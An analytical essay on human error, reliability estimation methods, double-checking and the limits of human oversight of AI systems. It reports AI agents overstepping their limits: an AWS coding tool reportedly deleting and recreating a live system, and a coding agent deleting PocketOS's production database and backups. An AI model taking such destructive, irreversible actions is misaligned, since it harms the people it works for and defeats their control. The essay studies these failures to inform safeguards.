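# Can humans be relied on to build reliable systems? Human error, organisational reliability and the limits of human oversight of AI

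## What does it mean to rely on people for safety?

Human reliability is the likelihood that a person will do what a task requires, under given conditions, without an error that matters. Engineers and psychologists have studied it for some sixty years, mostly in nuclear power, aviation and medicine. It now also applies to artificial intelligence (AI), because people specify what an AI system is for, test it before release, approve what it does and answer for it afterwards. Laws and user manuals name a person as the safeguard if the system goes wrong.

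The cause of a small outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in December 2025 is disputed. Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, went down in one of the company's two regions in mainland China. The Financial Times reported that engineers had let Amazon's own AI coding tools make changes unsupervised, and that one tool had deleted and rebuilt the system it was working on. The Decoder's summary of that report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, states that the outage lasted thirteen hours, that the tools had operator-level permissions, and that no rule required a second engineer to review their changes. AWS made such reviews mandatory only after the outage. Amazon rejects this account and blames "user error" in the form of misconfigured access controls, which it says could have led to the same result with any developer tool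 or manual action.

Kiro, one of the tools in the report, is an AI agent, which is a system that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a command line. Human oversight means the arrangements by which people monitor an AI system and can correct, override or stop it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the person overseeing an agent is often also its user, who wants the job done.

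To rely on people for safety is to arrange things so that harm follows unless somebody does the right thing. With such an agent, that responsibility can fall to designers, testers, an operator or the organisation they work within. Designers decide what the agent may do without asking. Testers judge whether it is fit for live systems. An operator sets it to work and, as reviewer, approves or rejects what it proposes. The organisation grants permissions, writes the rules on review and sets the pace. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that AWS's leadership had set a goal of 80 per cent weekly use and was tracking adoption closely.

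### Errors, and the layers meant to stop them

A human error is an action or omission that departs from what the person intended or from what the task required. The psychologist James Reason classified errors by where the departure happens, and his chapter *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* illustrates the scheme with medical examples. A doctor who means to prescribe 0.5 milligrams but writes 5 has made a slip, because the plan was right but the doctor carried it out wrongly. A nurse who forgets a dose until it is late has had a lapse. In a mistake, the person acts as planned, but the plan is wrong, as when a physician uses the wrong formula to adjust an antibiotic for a patient with kidney disease, or a junior doctor does not know that the dose needs adjusting.

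Violations are different because the person breaks a rule on purpose. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) describes most violations as well meant, in that people take shortcuts to get the work done. For example, a reviewer might approve a change without reading it because thirty more are waiting.

Each type of failure needs a different remedy. Slips and lapses happen in familiar work that needs little attention, so training will not remove them, as HSE warns, but better design makes them rarer. Training does help against mistakes. Violations are often a sign of an unworkable rule or a badly planned task. Mistakes are the hardest to detect. Flight Safety Foundation quotes Reason's remark that they can go unnoticed for long periods, and that people may still argue about them once they are discovered. A developer who trains an AI system towards the wrong objective, or tests it on unrepresentative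 cases, makes this kind of mistake, which is hard to notice because everyone does what they meant to do.

Hazardous industries put several defences between a hazard and the people it could hurt, so that safety doesn't depend on one person getting everything right. Some defences are mechanical, such as automatic shutdowns, and others rely on people. Reason (2000), in *Human error*, compared these layers to slices of Swiss cheese, with holes that keep opening, shutting and moving. For an accident to happen, the holes in many slices usually have to line up at the same moment. Reason traced the holes to active failures and latent conditions. Active failures are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the system, and their effects are immediate and usually short-lived. Latent conditions are flaws in design, procedure or management that go unnoticed, sometimes for years, until another event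 makes them matter.

The image became popular. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* quotes the safety expert Ronald Westrum, who once watched six conference speakers in a row show the same diagram. Its appeal is partly mathematical. If each of three layers lets through one hazard in a hundred, and the layers fail independently, only one hazard in a million gets past all three. But the model doesn't guarantee that the layers are independent, and one false assumption at the design stage can open a hole in all of them.

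The loss of a database at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms, illustrates latent conditions in an AI deployment. On 24 April 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database and its backups in nine seconds. The agent had been working in a test environment and had run into a problem with credentials. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* describes the surroundings in which it then acted. An access token intended for a limited function carried broad permissions. The cloud provider's interface asked for no confirmation before destroying a storage volume, and the backups sat on that same volume. The most recent usable restore point was months old. (Geo News' *AI agent goes rogue, deletes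 entire production database of company* reports that PocketOS recovered its data two days later; by Techzine's account the recovery was incomplete.)

The case is an odd fit for Reason's model because a machine performed the unsafe act. The human contributions were nearly all latent conditions, which Reason stressed people can find and repair before anything goes wrong.

### Reliability is not safety

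Reliability is the probability that a system performs its intended function without failure over a stated period or number of actions. *Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems* (Mishra, Rao and colleagues, 2024) applies standard reliability measures to AI, including the failure rate and the mean time between failures. If failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, the mean time between them is 1/λ hours, and the probability of running for t hours without a failure is e^(−λt). If actions fail independently, each with probability p, the probability of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n.

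Engineers often express reliability as a number of nines. A success rate of 99 per cent is two nines, 99.9 per cent is three, and each further nine divides the failure rate by ten.

| Success rate per action | Failures per million actions | Chance of 1,000 actions without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 99% (two nines) | 10,000 | 0.004% |
| 99.9% (three) | 1,000 | 37% |
| 99.99% (four) | 100 | 90% |
| 99.999% (five) | 10 | 99% |
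| 99.9999% (six) | 1 | 99.9% |

The last column assumes that one failure does not make another more likely. On that assumption, a reviewer who judges correctly 99 times in 100 is almost certain to make at least one mistake in a thousand approvals. Cloud companies measure uptime in the same way. Three nines, or 99.9 per cent, allows about 8.8 hours of downtime a year, so the thirteen hours reported for Cost Explorer would have exceeded the year's allowance in that region.

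Safety is different from reliability. Leveson (2026), in *Safety-III*, defines safety as freedom from losses that the people with a stake in a system find unacceptable. Her example is a gun, which is equally reliable in an empty desert and a crowded shopping mall but safe to fire only in the desert. The cloud interface at PocketOS was likewise reliable without being safe, since it received a valid token and a command to delete, and carried out the command. A system can also be safe but unreliable. A railway signal that turns red whenever a component fails may be unreliable and a nuisance without endangering anybody.

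Someone who performs a step in a process needs a low failure rate, which an observer can measure by counting failures. An overseer must also notice when a system that is working exactly to specification is about to do harm. There is often no list of right answers to check the overseer's judgements against.

### The argument, and two conclusions

The case against relying on people rests on five premises. The version below is reconstructed from several literatures, not taken from any one author.

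1. People err at rates that nobody can bring to zero. Reason thought errors could be anticipated and managed but never eradicated.
2. Human checks share blind spots. The same circumstances tend to provoke similar errors whoever is involved, in Reason's account, and a colleague who checks the work is often in the same circumstances.
3. Supervising a reliable machine weakens detection. Attention drifts, and overseers fall into automation bias, which means accepting an automated recommendation in place of one's own search for evidence.
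4. Organisations reduce these failures without abolishing them. Reason allowed that even the best still have accidents, and Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, recalls Charles Perrow's thesis that sufficiently complex systems make some catastrophes unavoidable.
5. Some AI failures may allow no recovery, so that nobody gets to learn from the first one.

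Therefore people cannot guarantee the safety of complex AI systems.

The claim about irrecoverable failure is the least settled of these. Agents have done things that nobody could undo, but a firm that loses its bookings can usually rebuild them by hand. We can only forecast whether an AI failure could leave a whole society unable to recover, so the claim has to keep the word "may".

The argument also depends on an unstated assumption that nothing else can make up for human fallibility. Automatic checks or mathematical proofs might, but people write the checks and choose what to prove. Some expect that well-aligned systems, which do what their developers and users intend, will need no overseer. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this depends on advances nobody has yet demonstrated. Somebody would still have to establish that the system was aligned, either directly or by trusting another machine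 to do it.

Even if all this is true, it supports only the modest conclusion that safety cannot be guaranteed. Nobody can guarantee the safety of an airliner either, yet people accept the risk of flying. The evidence only has to show that errors persist under good conditions and that some of them get past every check. Anyone who wanted to refute the conclusion would need a method of assurance that never depends on fallible human judgement.

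The claim that human effort will be inadequate is far stronger than the claim that people are fallible, and does not follow from it. It means that the risk left over when people have done their best is greater than anyone should accept. Supporting it requires a threshold of acceptable risk, an estimate of how often the whole arrangement fails, including its tools and second checks, and some reason to think that no feasible improvement would bring the failure rate under the threshold. Suppose a company makes a thousand irreversible decisions a year and will accept a one per cent annual chance of disaster. It can then tolerate a failure in about one decision in 100,000. Human effort is inadequate there if the company's people and tools together fail in one decision in a thousand, but adequate if they fail in one in a million, even though everyone involved is still fallible.

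The answer may well differ between deployments of the same technology. Dietterich's example is face recognition. In fifteen deployments at public events, South Wales Police caught 234 people with outstanding warrants and had 2,451 false alarms, so about 91 per cent of alerts were wrong. He could imagine a police force coping with that if people carefully checked every alarm, but not an officer using face recognition through a body camera in the middle of a gunfight. He concluded that nobody should deploy AI where the surrounding organisation cannot achieve high reliability.

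### Is "human error" the right thing to look at?

The safety researchers Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel would reject the argument's starting point. They see "human error" as a label for a symptom of how a system is designed, and think the label explains nothing. Dekker (2002), in *Reconstructing human contributions to accidents*, contrasts an old view with a new one. In the old view, the engineered system is basically safe and unreliable people threaten it. In the new view, the system gives people conflicting goals, and they must create whatever safety it has as they work.

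Dekker argues that the old view persists because of hindsight. After an airliner hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, in 1995, investigators attributed the crew's errors to haste, citing remarks made over more than half an hour of flight. Dekker objects that each remark was made in its own circumstances, with other events in between. The investigators connected the remarks into a pattern of "hurry", which they could do only because they knew how the flight ended. Listing what the pilots could have done differently also doesn't explain why they acted as they did.

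Amazon's statement about Cost Explorer is a fair example of the old view. By calling the misconfigured role "user error", Amazon treats it as somebody's personal failing, although it is a latent condition of the kind Dekker would have investigators pursue. Why did the role carry such broad permissions, and why did nobody have to review the change? Amazon may be right that an ordinary script could have done the same damage, which would make those questions more pressing.

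Hollnagel distinguishes two conceptions of safety. *From Safety-I to Safety-II*, a white paper from EUROCONTROL, the European air-traffic management organisation, describes the usual conception, Safety-I, as a state in which "as few things as possible go wrong". Under Safety-II, the aim is for as many things as possible to go right, and people are treated as a resource because they adapt to what designers did not foresee. Leveson is scathing about this. She objects that a chemical plant can meet its daily quota, which is something going right, and poison its surroundings on the same day. She also denies that any industry ever worked in the merely reactive way that Hollnagel attributes to Safety-I. Her criticism of the wording is hard to answer, but it does not refute a point that Reason made as well: successful adjustments rarely attract attention, so a count of errors omits the occasions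 when somebody noticed something odd and prevented an accident.

Asking whether people are reliable enough treats reliability as a trait of individuals. Dekker's approach leads one to ask instead which arrangements of people, tools and tasks are reliable enough, and for what purpose. But tracing failures back to design still leads to people, since designers and managers are fallible too, and Reason considered latent conditions inevitable. The modest conclusion that people cannot guarantee safety therefore holds despite the objection. The claim that their efforts will prove inadequate becomes harder to establish, because poor performance in a badly designed task is weak evidence of how people would perform in a better one.

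Measured error rates also become harder to interpret. In *Doctors Are More Dangerous Than Gun Owners*, Dekker criticises using error counts as a guide to safety, though he admits that viable alternatives are difficult to propose. Such doubts are common enough that *State of science: evolving perspectives on human error*, an ergonomics review of sixty years of research, discusses whether the whole approach is useful. Error rates still have some value, but a rate of one error in a hundred describes a particular task, done with particular tools by someone more or less tired, and it can change if any of these changes.

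## How often do people make mistakes?

Analysts measure how often people make mistakes using the human error probability, which is the number of errors in a given task divided by the number of opportunities for error. A nurse who gives 200 doses and gets four wrong has an error probability of 0.02 per dose. Dividing the same four errors by the number of patients or shifts would give a different, often higher, figure.

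Too few operators have ever faced a reactor cooling failure for anyone to work out their error rate by counting mistakes, as can be done for doses. The nuclear industry therefore developed human reliability analysis, in which an analyst breaks a task into steps and estimates how likely a person is to get each one wrong. For *Review of human reliability assessment methods*, a report for HSE, Bell and Holroyd (2009) searched the literature and found 72 candidate tools. They thought 17 of them might be useful for major hazards.

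### Estimating an error rate

The best-known method is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Alan Swain developed at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) appeared as a draft for comment, and the final version followed in 1983. An analyst looks up a nominal error rate for each step of a task, adjusts it for conditions such as stress or poor equipment, and draws a tree of all the ways the task can fail. The analyst also allows for dependence, the degree to which one failure makes the next more likely.

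In the 1983 tables, an operator who works through a short written list and ticks off each item has a 0.001 chance of omitting any given item. The chance is 0.01 if the list is long and the operator doesn't tick off items, and 0.05 if the operator should be using the written procedure but isn't. Suppose a task has ten items and fails if the operator omits any of them. At 0.001 per item, the chance of failure is 1 − 0.999^10, or just under 0.01, so adding the ten rates gives almost the right answer. At 0.05 per item, it is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 0.40, but adding the rates would give 0.50. Swain and Guttmann therefore recommend adding the rates only where each is 0.01 or less.

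THERP is thorough but slow, and its users may need a week or two of training. Jerry Williams, then at Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board, proposed a quicker method in 1985, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART). The analyst assigns the whole task to one of nine generic types, each with a nominal error probability, and then picks from a list of 38 error-producing conditions. Each condition has a maximum effect, which is the most by which it could multiply the error rate. The formula is

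P = P₀ × [(E₁ − 1) × A₁ + 1] × [(E₂ − 1) × A₂ + 1] × …

where P₀ is the nominal probability, E is the maximum effect of a condition, and A is the proportion of that effect which the analyst thinks applies, from 0 to 1. When A is 0, the bracket equals 1 and the condition changes nothing. When A is 1, the bracket equals E.

| Type of task in HEART | Nominal error probability |
|---|---|
| Totally unfamiliar, done at speed, with no real idea of the consequences | 0.55 |
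| Changing a system's state in a single attempt, without supervision or procedures | 0.26 |
| Routine, highly practised and rapid, needing little skill | 0.02 |
| Changing a system's state by following procedures, with some checking | 0.003 |
| Completely familiar and well designed, done by an expert who has time to correct errors | 0.0004 |
| Responding to a command while an automated system interprets the situation accurately | 0.00002 |

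If approving requests for access to a company's systems counts as a routine, practised task, an engineer doing it has a nominal error rate of 0.02. A shortage of time for noticing and correcting errors can multiply that rate by up to 11. If the analyst judges that 0.4 of this effect applies, the multiplier is (11 − 1) × 0.4 + 1 = 5, and the error probability is 0.02 × 5 = 0.10, or one request in ten.

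Several conditions together can make an error much more likely. In an example that Bell and Holroyd reproduce, somebody follows procedures to change a system's state, a task with a nominal error rate of 0.003. The person is somewhat inexperienced (a factor of 1.8), has to apply a technique opposite to the one they learned (6), and misjudges the risk (3.4). Multiplying the nominal rate by these factors gives an expected error rate of 0.11, or about one in nine.

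A later American method, SPAR-H, is simpler still. It divides work into diagnosis, with a base rate of 0.01, and action, with a base rate of 0.001, and the analyst adjusts for eight factors, including available time, stress, training and fitness for duty. Multiplying can produce nonsense here. If the factors for a diagnosis come to 200, the "probability" of error is 2. SPAR-H's worksheet avoids this with a correction, in which N is the base rate and F the combined factor:

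P = (N × F) / [N × (F − 1) + 1]

In the same case, P is 2 / 2.99, or about 0.67. The correction amounts to multiplying the odds of an error instead of its probability, so P can never exceed one.

### How good are the estimates?

These figures look more exact than they are. The base rates in SPAR-H came from calibration against other methods, and the proportions in HEART are matters of opinion. Rating the engineer's time pressure at 0.8 instead of 0.4 would raise the error probability to 0.18, and rating it at 0.1 would lower it to 0.04. Bell and Holroyd warn that two assessors can reach very different answers for the same task, and that some may count a condition twice because the task description already includes it. HSE also criticises companies for quoting precise probabilities of human failure, usually very low ones, without recording their assumptions or data sources.

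Testing has nonetheless given the methods some support. In 1997 Barry Kirwan and colleagues asked 30 practitioners to estimate the error rates of 30 tasks for which the researchers already knew the true rates. Ten people used THERP, ten used HEART and ten used JHEDI, a proprietary nuclear method. No method was more accurate than the others. The estimates of 23 of the 30 people correlated significantly with the true rates, and roughly seven estimates in ten fell within a factor of ten. That is better than guessing, but the margin is wide. An estimate of one error in a hundred would count as a success if the true rate were anywhere from one in a thousand to one in ten.

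A harder test, the International HRA Empirical Study (concluded in Forester, Dang and colleagues, 2014), used real control-room crews. Teams of analysts used different methods to predict how the crews would perform in emergencies at the Halden research simulator in Norway. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the experimenters then ran the crews through the emergencies, and an independent group of experts compared the predictions with what happened. One phase covered nine actions after a tube ruptured in a steam generator, and another covered four actions after a loss of feedwater, the water that a steam generator boils.

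*Model, Method, and Data Issues in Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* notes that the analysts' predictions were too low in one accident scenario and too high in another, and that the spread of calculated and experimental results was "close to three digits", or nearly a factor of a thousand. The predictions depended heavily on the analyst's knowledge and experience, because the methods gave too little guidance. The NRC also supported a follow-up with American crews in an American plant simulator, which broadly agreed with these findings.

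Bell and Williams (2016) reached a more positive conclusion in *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*. They reviewed about 25,000 papers and other sources to see whether thirty years of research supported HEART's multipliers. Only 180 papers met their criteria, which included at least ten people per experimental condition and usable error data. They concluded that 32 of HEART's 38 error-producing conditions were fit for purpose and that six needed revision. They also added distraction, which can multiply errors by up to four, and time of day, because errors are about 2.4 times as likely at the worst time, around 3 a.m., as at the best, around 4 p.m.

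There are reasons to discount this a little. Williams invented HEART, and his firm helped pay for the review. The reviewers also judged a condition fit for purpose if they found no new evidence against it, and for some conditions they found almost no evidence at all. Their figure for the effect of an unnecessary extra team member, for example, rests largely on one study of driving tests. But Bell and Williams make a fair distinction between the order of the conditions and the size of their effects. They doubt the exact figures, but they are confident that time pressure, which multiplies errors by about 11, is far worse than boredom, which multiplies them by about 1.4.

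The same distinction applies to human reliability analysis generally. It is quite good for identifying which of two tasks is more error-prone and what to change, but poor for establishing that people will fail less than once in 100,000 decisions, and the data are thinnest at such low rates. None of its nominal error rates is zero, so it supports the modest conclusion that people cannot guarantee safety. It cannot establish whether human effort is adequate when the acceptable failure rate is very low.

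### Errors in ordinary work

Field studies avoid some of this trouble because someone counts the errors. Raymond Panko, who collected spreadsheet audits for years, reported in *What We Know About Spreadsheet Errors* (1998, later revised) that even carefully developed spreadsheets have errors in 1 per cent or more of their formula cells. Auditors found at least one error in about nine out of ten spreadsheets. These findings are consistent. If each formula has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, a spreadsheet with 200 formulas has an 87 per cent chance (1 − 0.99^200) of containing at least one error.

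In medicine, the error rate depends heavily on what counts as an error. In *Medication Errors Observed in 36 Health Care Facilities* (2002), Barker, Flynn and colleagues had observers watch staff give patients their drugs and compare each dose with the doctor's order. Of 3,216 doses, 605 (19 per cent) were wrong, but 43 per cent of these errors were doses given at the wrong time. The researchers judged 7 per cent of the errors potentially harmful, which is about 1.3 per cent of all doses, or one in 75.

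Software errors are usually counted per thousand lines of code. Steve McConnell's handbook *Code Complete* (2004) puts the industry average at 1 to 25 errors per thousand lines of delivered software. Programmers make more errors than that, since these are the ones left after they have reviewed and tested their work. Lines of code are also a crude measure of opportunities for error, because a line that sets a colour counts the same as one that controls who can delete a database.

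These people were doing familiar jobs for which they had trained, and none was working in an emergency. Yet their error rates were often about one in a hundred, higher where the definition of an error was strict and lower where others had already checked the work. The rates in THERP and SPAR-H, between 0.001 and 0.01 for ordinary steps, are if anything slightly too low.

### Why are disasters so much rarer?

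If people err once in a hundred or a thousand actions, it seems odd that anyone survives a drive to work. A widely read post on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI and rationality, makes this its theme. alyssavance (2022), in *Humans are very reliable agents*, starts from the fact that the United States has about one traffic death per 100 million miles driven. If a driver makes 100 decisions a mile, the sum is

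100,000,000 miles × 100 decisions per mile = 10,000,000,000 decisions per death.

One fatal failure in ten billion decisions is a reliability of ten nines, or 99.99999999 per cent (the post prints one nine too many). That is about a hundred thousand times better than the text-generation models the post uses as its example of very reliable deep learning in 2022. The post makes similar estimates for other activities. Cosmetic surgery kills about one in 300,000 healthy patients, so if each operation includes 200 chances to kill the patient, surgeons make a fatal mistake at about one in 60 million of those chances. Americans buy about ten billion rounds of ammunition a year and have about 500 accidental gun deaths, or one for every 20 million rounds.

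Nobody has counted how many decisions drivers make, and assuming ten a mile instead of 100 changes the estimate to one in a billion. alyssavance calls the figures rough and expects people to quibble with them, but insists that the conclusion would survive. I think the more serious problem is that the estimate counts only deaths, so it omits non-fatal mistakes such as drifting out of lane, braking too late or scraping a gatepost.

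One commenter on the post, ArthurB, objected that a driver does not make 100 life-or-death decisions a mile, because another decision can easily correct most of the wrong ones. Others gave some of the credit to the engineers who design roads and vehicles, and pointed out that surgery was much deadlier before better tools, procedures and training. A commenter called Bucky suspected a selection effect, because tasks that people could not do reliably would not exist or would be less demanding.

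Road safety must depend heavily on correcting errors. Suppose that drivers get one decision in a thousand wrong, which is SPAR-H's base rate for actions. At 100 decisions a mile, they make an error every ten miles. If one decision in ten billion ends in a death, then one error in ten million does. The driver's own accuracy accounts for three of the ten nines, and the other seven come from what happens after an error, such as the driver steering back, another driver braking, a wide verge or a seat belt, and from many errors being harmless anyway.

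Aviation provides direct evidence that people supply some of that correction. In *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (2019), Holbrook and colleagues at NASA used observations of normal flights, which showed that pilots had to manage an aircraft malfunction on about 20 per cent of them. They compared this with a decade of accidents, assumed that human error caused 80 per cent of those accidents, and estimated that pilots managed a malfunction on about 157,000 flights for every accident attributed to human error. The ratio overstates how often pilots prevent accidents, since many malfunctions are minor and would not have brought the aircraft down, but it still supports the point Reason and Hollnagel made about successful adjustments.

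The two bodies of evidence are therefore compatible. Errors in individual actions are common, but disasters are rare where people quickly find out that something is wrong and have the time and means to fix it. HEART's list of conditions fits this explanation. Unfamiliarity has the largest multiplier and can multiply errors by 17, but the second largest, 11, is for too little time to detect and correct an error. Having no obvious way to reverse an unintended action can multiply errors by 8, and poor system feedback by 4.

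### Which AI tasks are forgiving?

Some work with AI has the features that protect drivers and pilots. If a programmer runs a coding agent's change in a separate copy of the project and a test fails, the programmer learns of the error within minutes and can discard the change, so mistakes may be frequent without being dangerous. The protection is weaker against silent defects, which are errors that the available automatic checks miss, because the programmer gets no signal that anything needs correcting.

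Feedback is not enough without a way to recover. When the agent at PocketOS deleted the company's database, the loss was obvious almost at once, but the backups were gone too. The deletion took nine seconds, so nobody had time to intervene. A driver who drifts towards the verge usually has time to steer back, because engineers expect drivers to drift and build roads with verges.

A tester who overlooks a dangerous behaviour before a model's release may not find out for months, or ever if the behaviour appears only in rare circumstances. The company can withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall one that thousands of people have downloaded. A mistake in choosing what to train a system for can also go unnoticed, because the choice can look successful on every measure the developers thought to use. Mishra and colleagues propose using THERP to estimate error rates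 in the development and operation of AI, and they list mislabelled training data and tests skipped under time pressure among the early human errors that cause failures.

If the engineer with a nominal error rate of 0.02 now approves an AI agent's changes to a live system, and nobody can reverse those changes, the full factor of 8 applies. If the engineer also gets poor feedback, and the analyst applies half of that effect, the second factor is (4 − 1) × 0.5 + 1 = 2.5. The estimated error rate is then 0.02 × 8 × 2.5 = 0.40, so the engineer goes from one error in fifty to two in five with no change in skill. This figure is only an illustration, because HEART's multipliers come from older kinds of work.

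Drivers' ten nines also depend on decades of safety work. Engineers and regulators improved roads, cars and operating theatres, largely by studying what had killed people. alyssavance expects commercial pressure to push AI developers towards similar reliability, but worries that the resulting systems could be almost always safe and still fail catastrophically in conditions nobody anticipated. Developers can learn from such a failure, as road engineers did, if it can be undone. Otherwise, they would need safeguards in place before it first happens.

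## Does a second check catch what the first one missed?

The most common safeguard against one person's error is a check by a second person. AWS made peer review compulsory after the Cost Explorer outage, many hospitals ask two nurses to check dangerous drugs, and journals send papers to several reviewers. A second check is appealing because the chances of a miss multiply, as they do with the slices of cheese in Reason's model. If two reviewers each miss one faulty change in 100, and their misses are independent, both will miss only one in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.01).

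The multiplication is valid only if the checks are independent, meaning the second reviewer is no more likely to miss a fault that the first one missed than any other fault.

### What dependence does to the arithmetic

The THERP handbook has equations for checks that are not independent. If P is the second check's ordinary chance of failing, its chance of failing once the first has failed is

- (1 + 19P) / 20 for low dependence,
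- (1 + 6P) / 7 for moderate dependence,
- (1 + P) / 2 for high dependence.

With no dependence the chance stays at P, and with complete dependence it is 1. The table applies these equations to two reviewers who each miss one fault in 100.

| Dependence | Chance that the second misses what the first missed | Chance that both miss a fault |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 0.0001 (1 in 10,000) |
| Low | 0.06 | 0.0006 (1 in 1,700) |
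| Moderate | 0.15 | 0.0015 (1 in 660) |
| High | 0.51 | 0.005 (1 in 200) |
| Complete | 1 | 0.01 (1 in 100) |

Even low dependence between two reviewers makes them six times as likely to both miss a fault as they would be if their errors were independent. At high dependence, the second reviewer only halves the number of faults that get through.

Each equation is a weighted average of P and certain failure, which gets a weight of 5, 14.3 or 50 per cent. These weights were guesses. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, report that the handbook gave no documented basis for them and recommended revising them when data became available, but that analysts have used them unchanged for over forty years. Yang and Park estimated the weights from the errors of student operators who were raising the power of a simulated reactor. For the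 eight pairs of actions they list, the weight ranged from 20 to 100 per cent, always above the 14.3 per cent that THERP uses for "moderate" dependence.

Those figures are probably too high. Each is based on one or two joint failures in 12 to 16 trials, and the list includes only pairs with at least one joint failure. The figures also describe successive actions by the same operator, and a second person's errors might well depend less on the first person's. Still, the data give no reason to think that 5 per cent is a cautious assumption.

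Two reviewers can miss the same problem for several reasons. Engineers who trained together may have the same gaps in their knowledge. If the description of a change doesn't mention that an access token has broad permissions, neither reviewer will consider it. A reviewer who can see that a colleague has already approved the change has less reason to look closely, especially if the colleague is known to be careful.

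Two reviewers who never communicate can also miss the same faults, because some faults are harder to see than others. Suppose every reviewer catches the same 98 faults out of 100 and has an even chance of missing each of the other two. Each reviewer then misses one fault in 100 on average. Two reviewers both miss, on average, a quarter of the hard faults, which is one fault in 200, the same as THERP's figure for high dependence.

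### What do second checkers find?

Researchers can measure a checker's performance by planting errors and counting how many the checker reports. Godlee, Gale and Martyn did this at the British Medical Journal for *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports* (1998). They added eight weaknesses to a paper that the journal had accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who returned a review noticed about two of the eight on average. Neither hiding the authors' names from reviewers nor making reviewers sign their reports helped them find more.

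Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) repeated the exercise with 607 of the journal's reviewers in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* Each test paper had nine major errors. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 in the first paper, and training made little difference to how many they found in later papers. At that rate a single reviewer misses 71 per cent of the errors, and three reviewers whose misses were independent would together miss 36 per cent (0.71³). A real panel would do worse, because reviewers spotted some errors, such as biased randomisation, far more often than others.

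These results are a little unfair to reviewers, whose job is to advise on whether to publish. A reviewer who has found two fatal flaws has little reason to look for a third. But an engineer approving a change to a live system often also has to make a decision without being asked to list every fault.

People whose task is to find defects do better. In a code inspection, programmers read code methodically to find errors. McConnell's *Code Complete* gives typical detection rates of about 60 per cent for formal inspections and 25 per cent for informal reviews. Panko tested the method on spreadsheets by having 60 students inspect a spreadsheet with eight planted errors. Students working alone found 63 per cent of the errors, and groups of three found 83 per cent. Three independent inspectors would have found 95 per cent between them (1 − 0.37³). The groups therefore missed 17 per cent of the errors,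 about three times the 5 per cent expected from independent inspectors but less than half the 37 per cent missed by students working alone.

Studies of double-checking medicines are less encouraging. In *Administering restricted medications in hospital* (1992), Kruse, Johnson and colleagues compared nurses giving drugs singly and in pairs on Australian geriatric wards. The error rate was 2.98 per thousand doses with one nurse and 2.12 with two, a reduction of less than a third. For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021), Westbrook, Li and colleagues watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. The nurses nearly always did the required double checks, but rarely independently. Usually the first nurse told the second what to expect, and these checks were no better than single ones. The study was not a randomised trial, and hospitals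 tend to require double checks for riskier drugs, so the comparison may hide some benefit.

*A Randomized Controlled Trial on the Effect of a Double Check on the Detection of Medication Errors* (Douglass, Elder and colleagues, 2018) avoided that problem by using simulated patients and planted errors. Adding a second nurse raised detection of a wrong vial from 54 to 100 per cent, but raised detection of a dose that was wrong for the patient's weight only from 9 to 33 per cent. Finding a wrong dose requires redoing the calculation, while reading the label is enough to spot a wrong vial.

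### Programs that fail together

On a ward, it is hard to tell whether a second nurse missed an error because of the first nurse's influence or because the error was hard to spot. An experiment with software came close to separating the two explanations. In N-version programming, several programmers write the same program separately, all the versions run at once, and the system adopts the majority's answer. The method was expected to be very reliable because separately written programs were assumed to fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption.

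Researchers had 27 students at two universities, in Virginia and California, each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers accepted it. They then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

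The programs were very good individually. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.0007. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same input about 126 times in the million tests. This happened 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot the second case. Four students wrongly assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which is true in theory but not with the computer's limited precision. The students made these mistakes without copying one another, because the same parts of the problem were difficult for all of them.

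The result caused a bitter dispute. Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), the leading proponent of N-version programming, dismissed the students' work as a "casual programming process" and conjectured that a rigorous one would have removed most of the faults. He and his colleagues had produced six programs under stricter rules, and found only one identical pair among the 82 faults they removed before accepting the programs. Knight and Leveson argued in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that two programs could fail on the same input without sharing identical faults, because different faults in unrelated parts of the programs could have that effect. They found no sign that the UCLA study had tested whether the programs failed independently. A NASA-led group that included John Kelly, one of the critics, did test this on 20 programs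 for *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. By Knight and Leveson's account, the group reached the same conclusion as they had.

Knight and Leveson had the stronger case, at least against assuming that programs fail independently. Their own figures show that redundancy still helped, which they never denied. When three of their programs voted, the average failure rate fell from 700 per million inputs to about 40, a reduction of about 94 per cent. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have fallen to about one per million.

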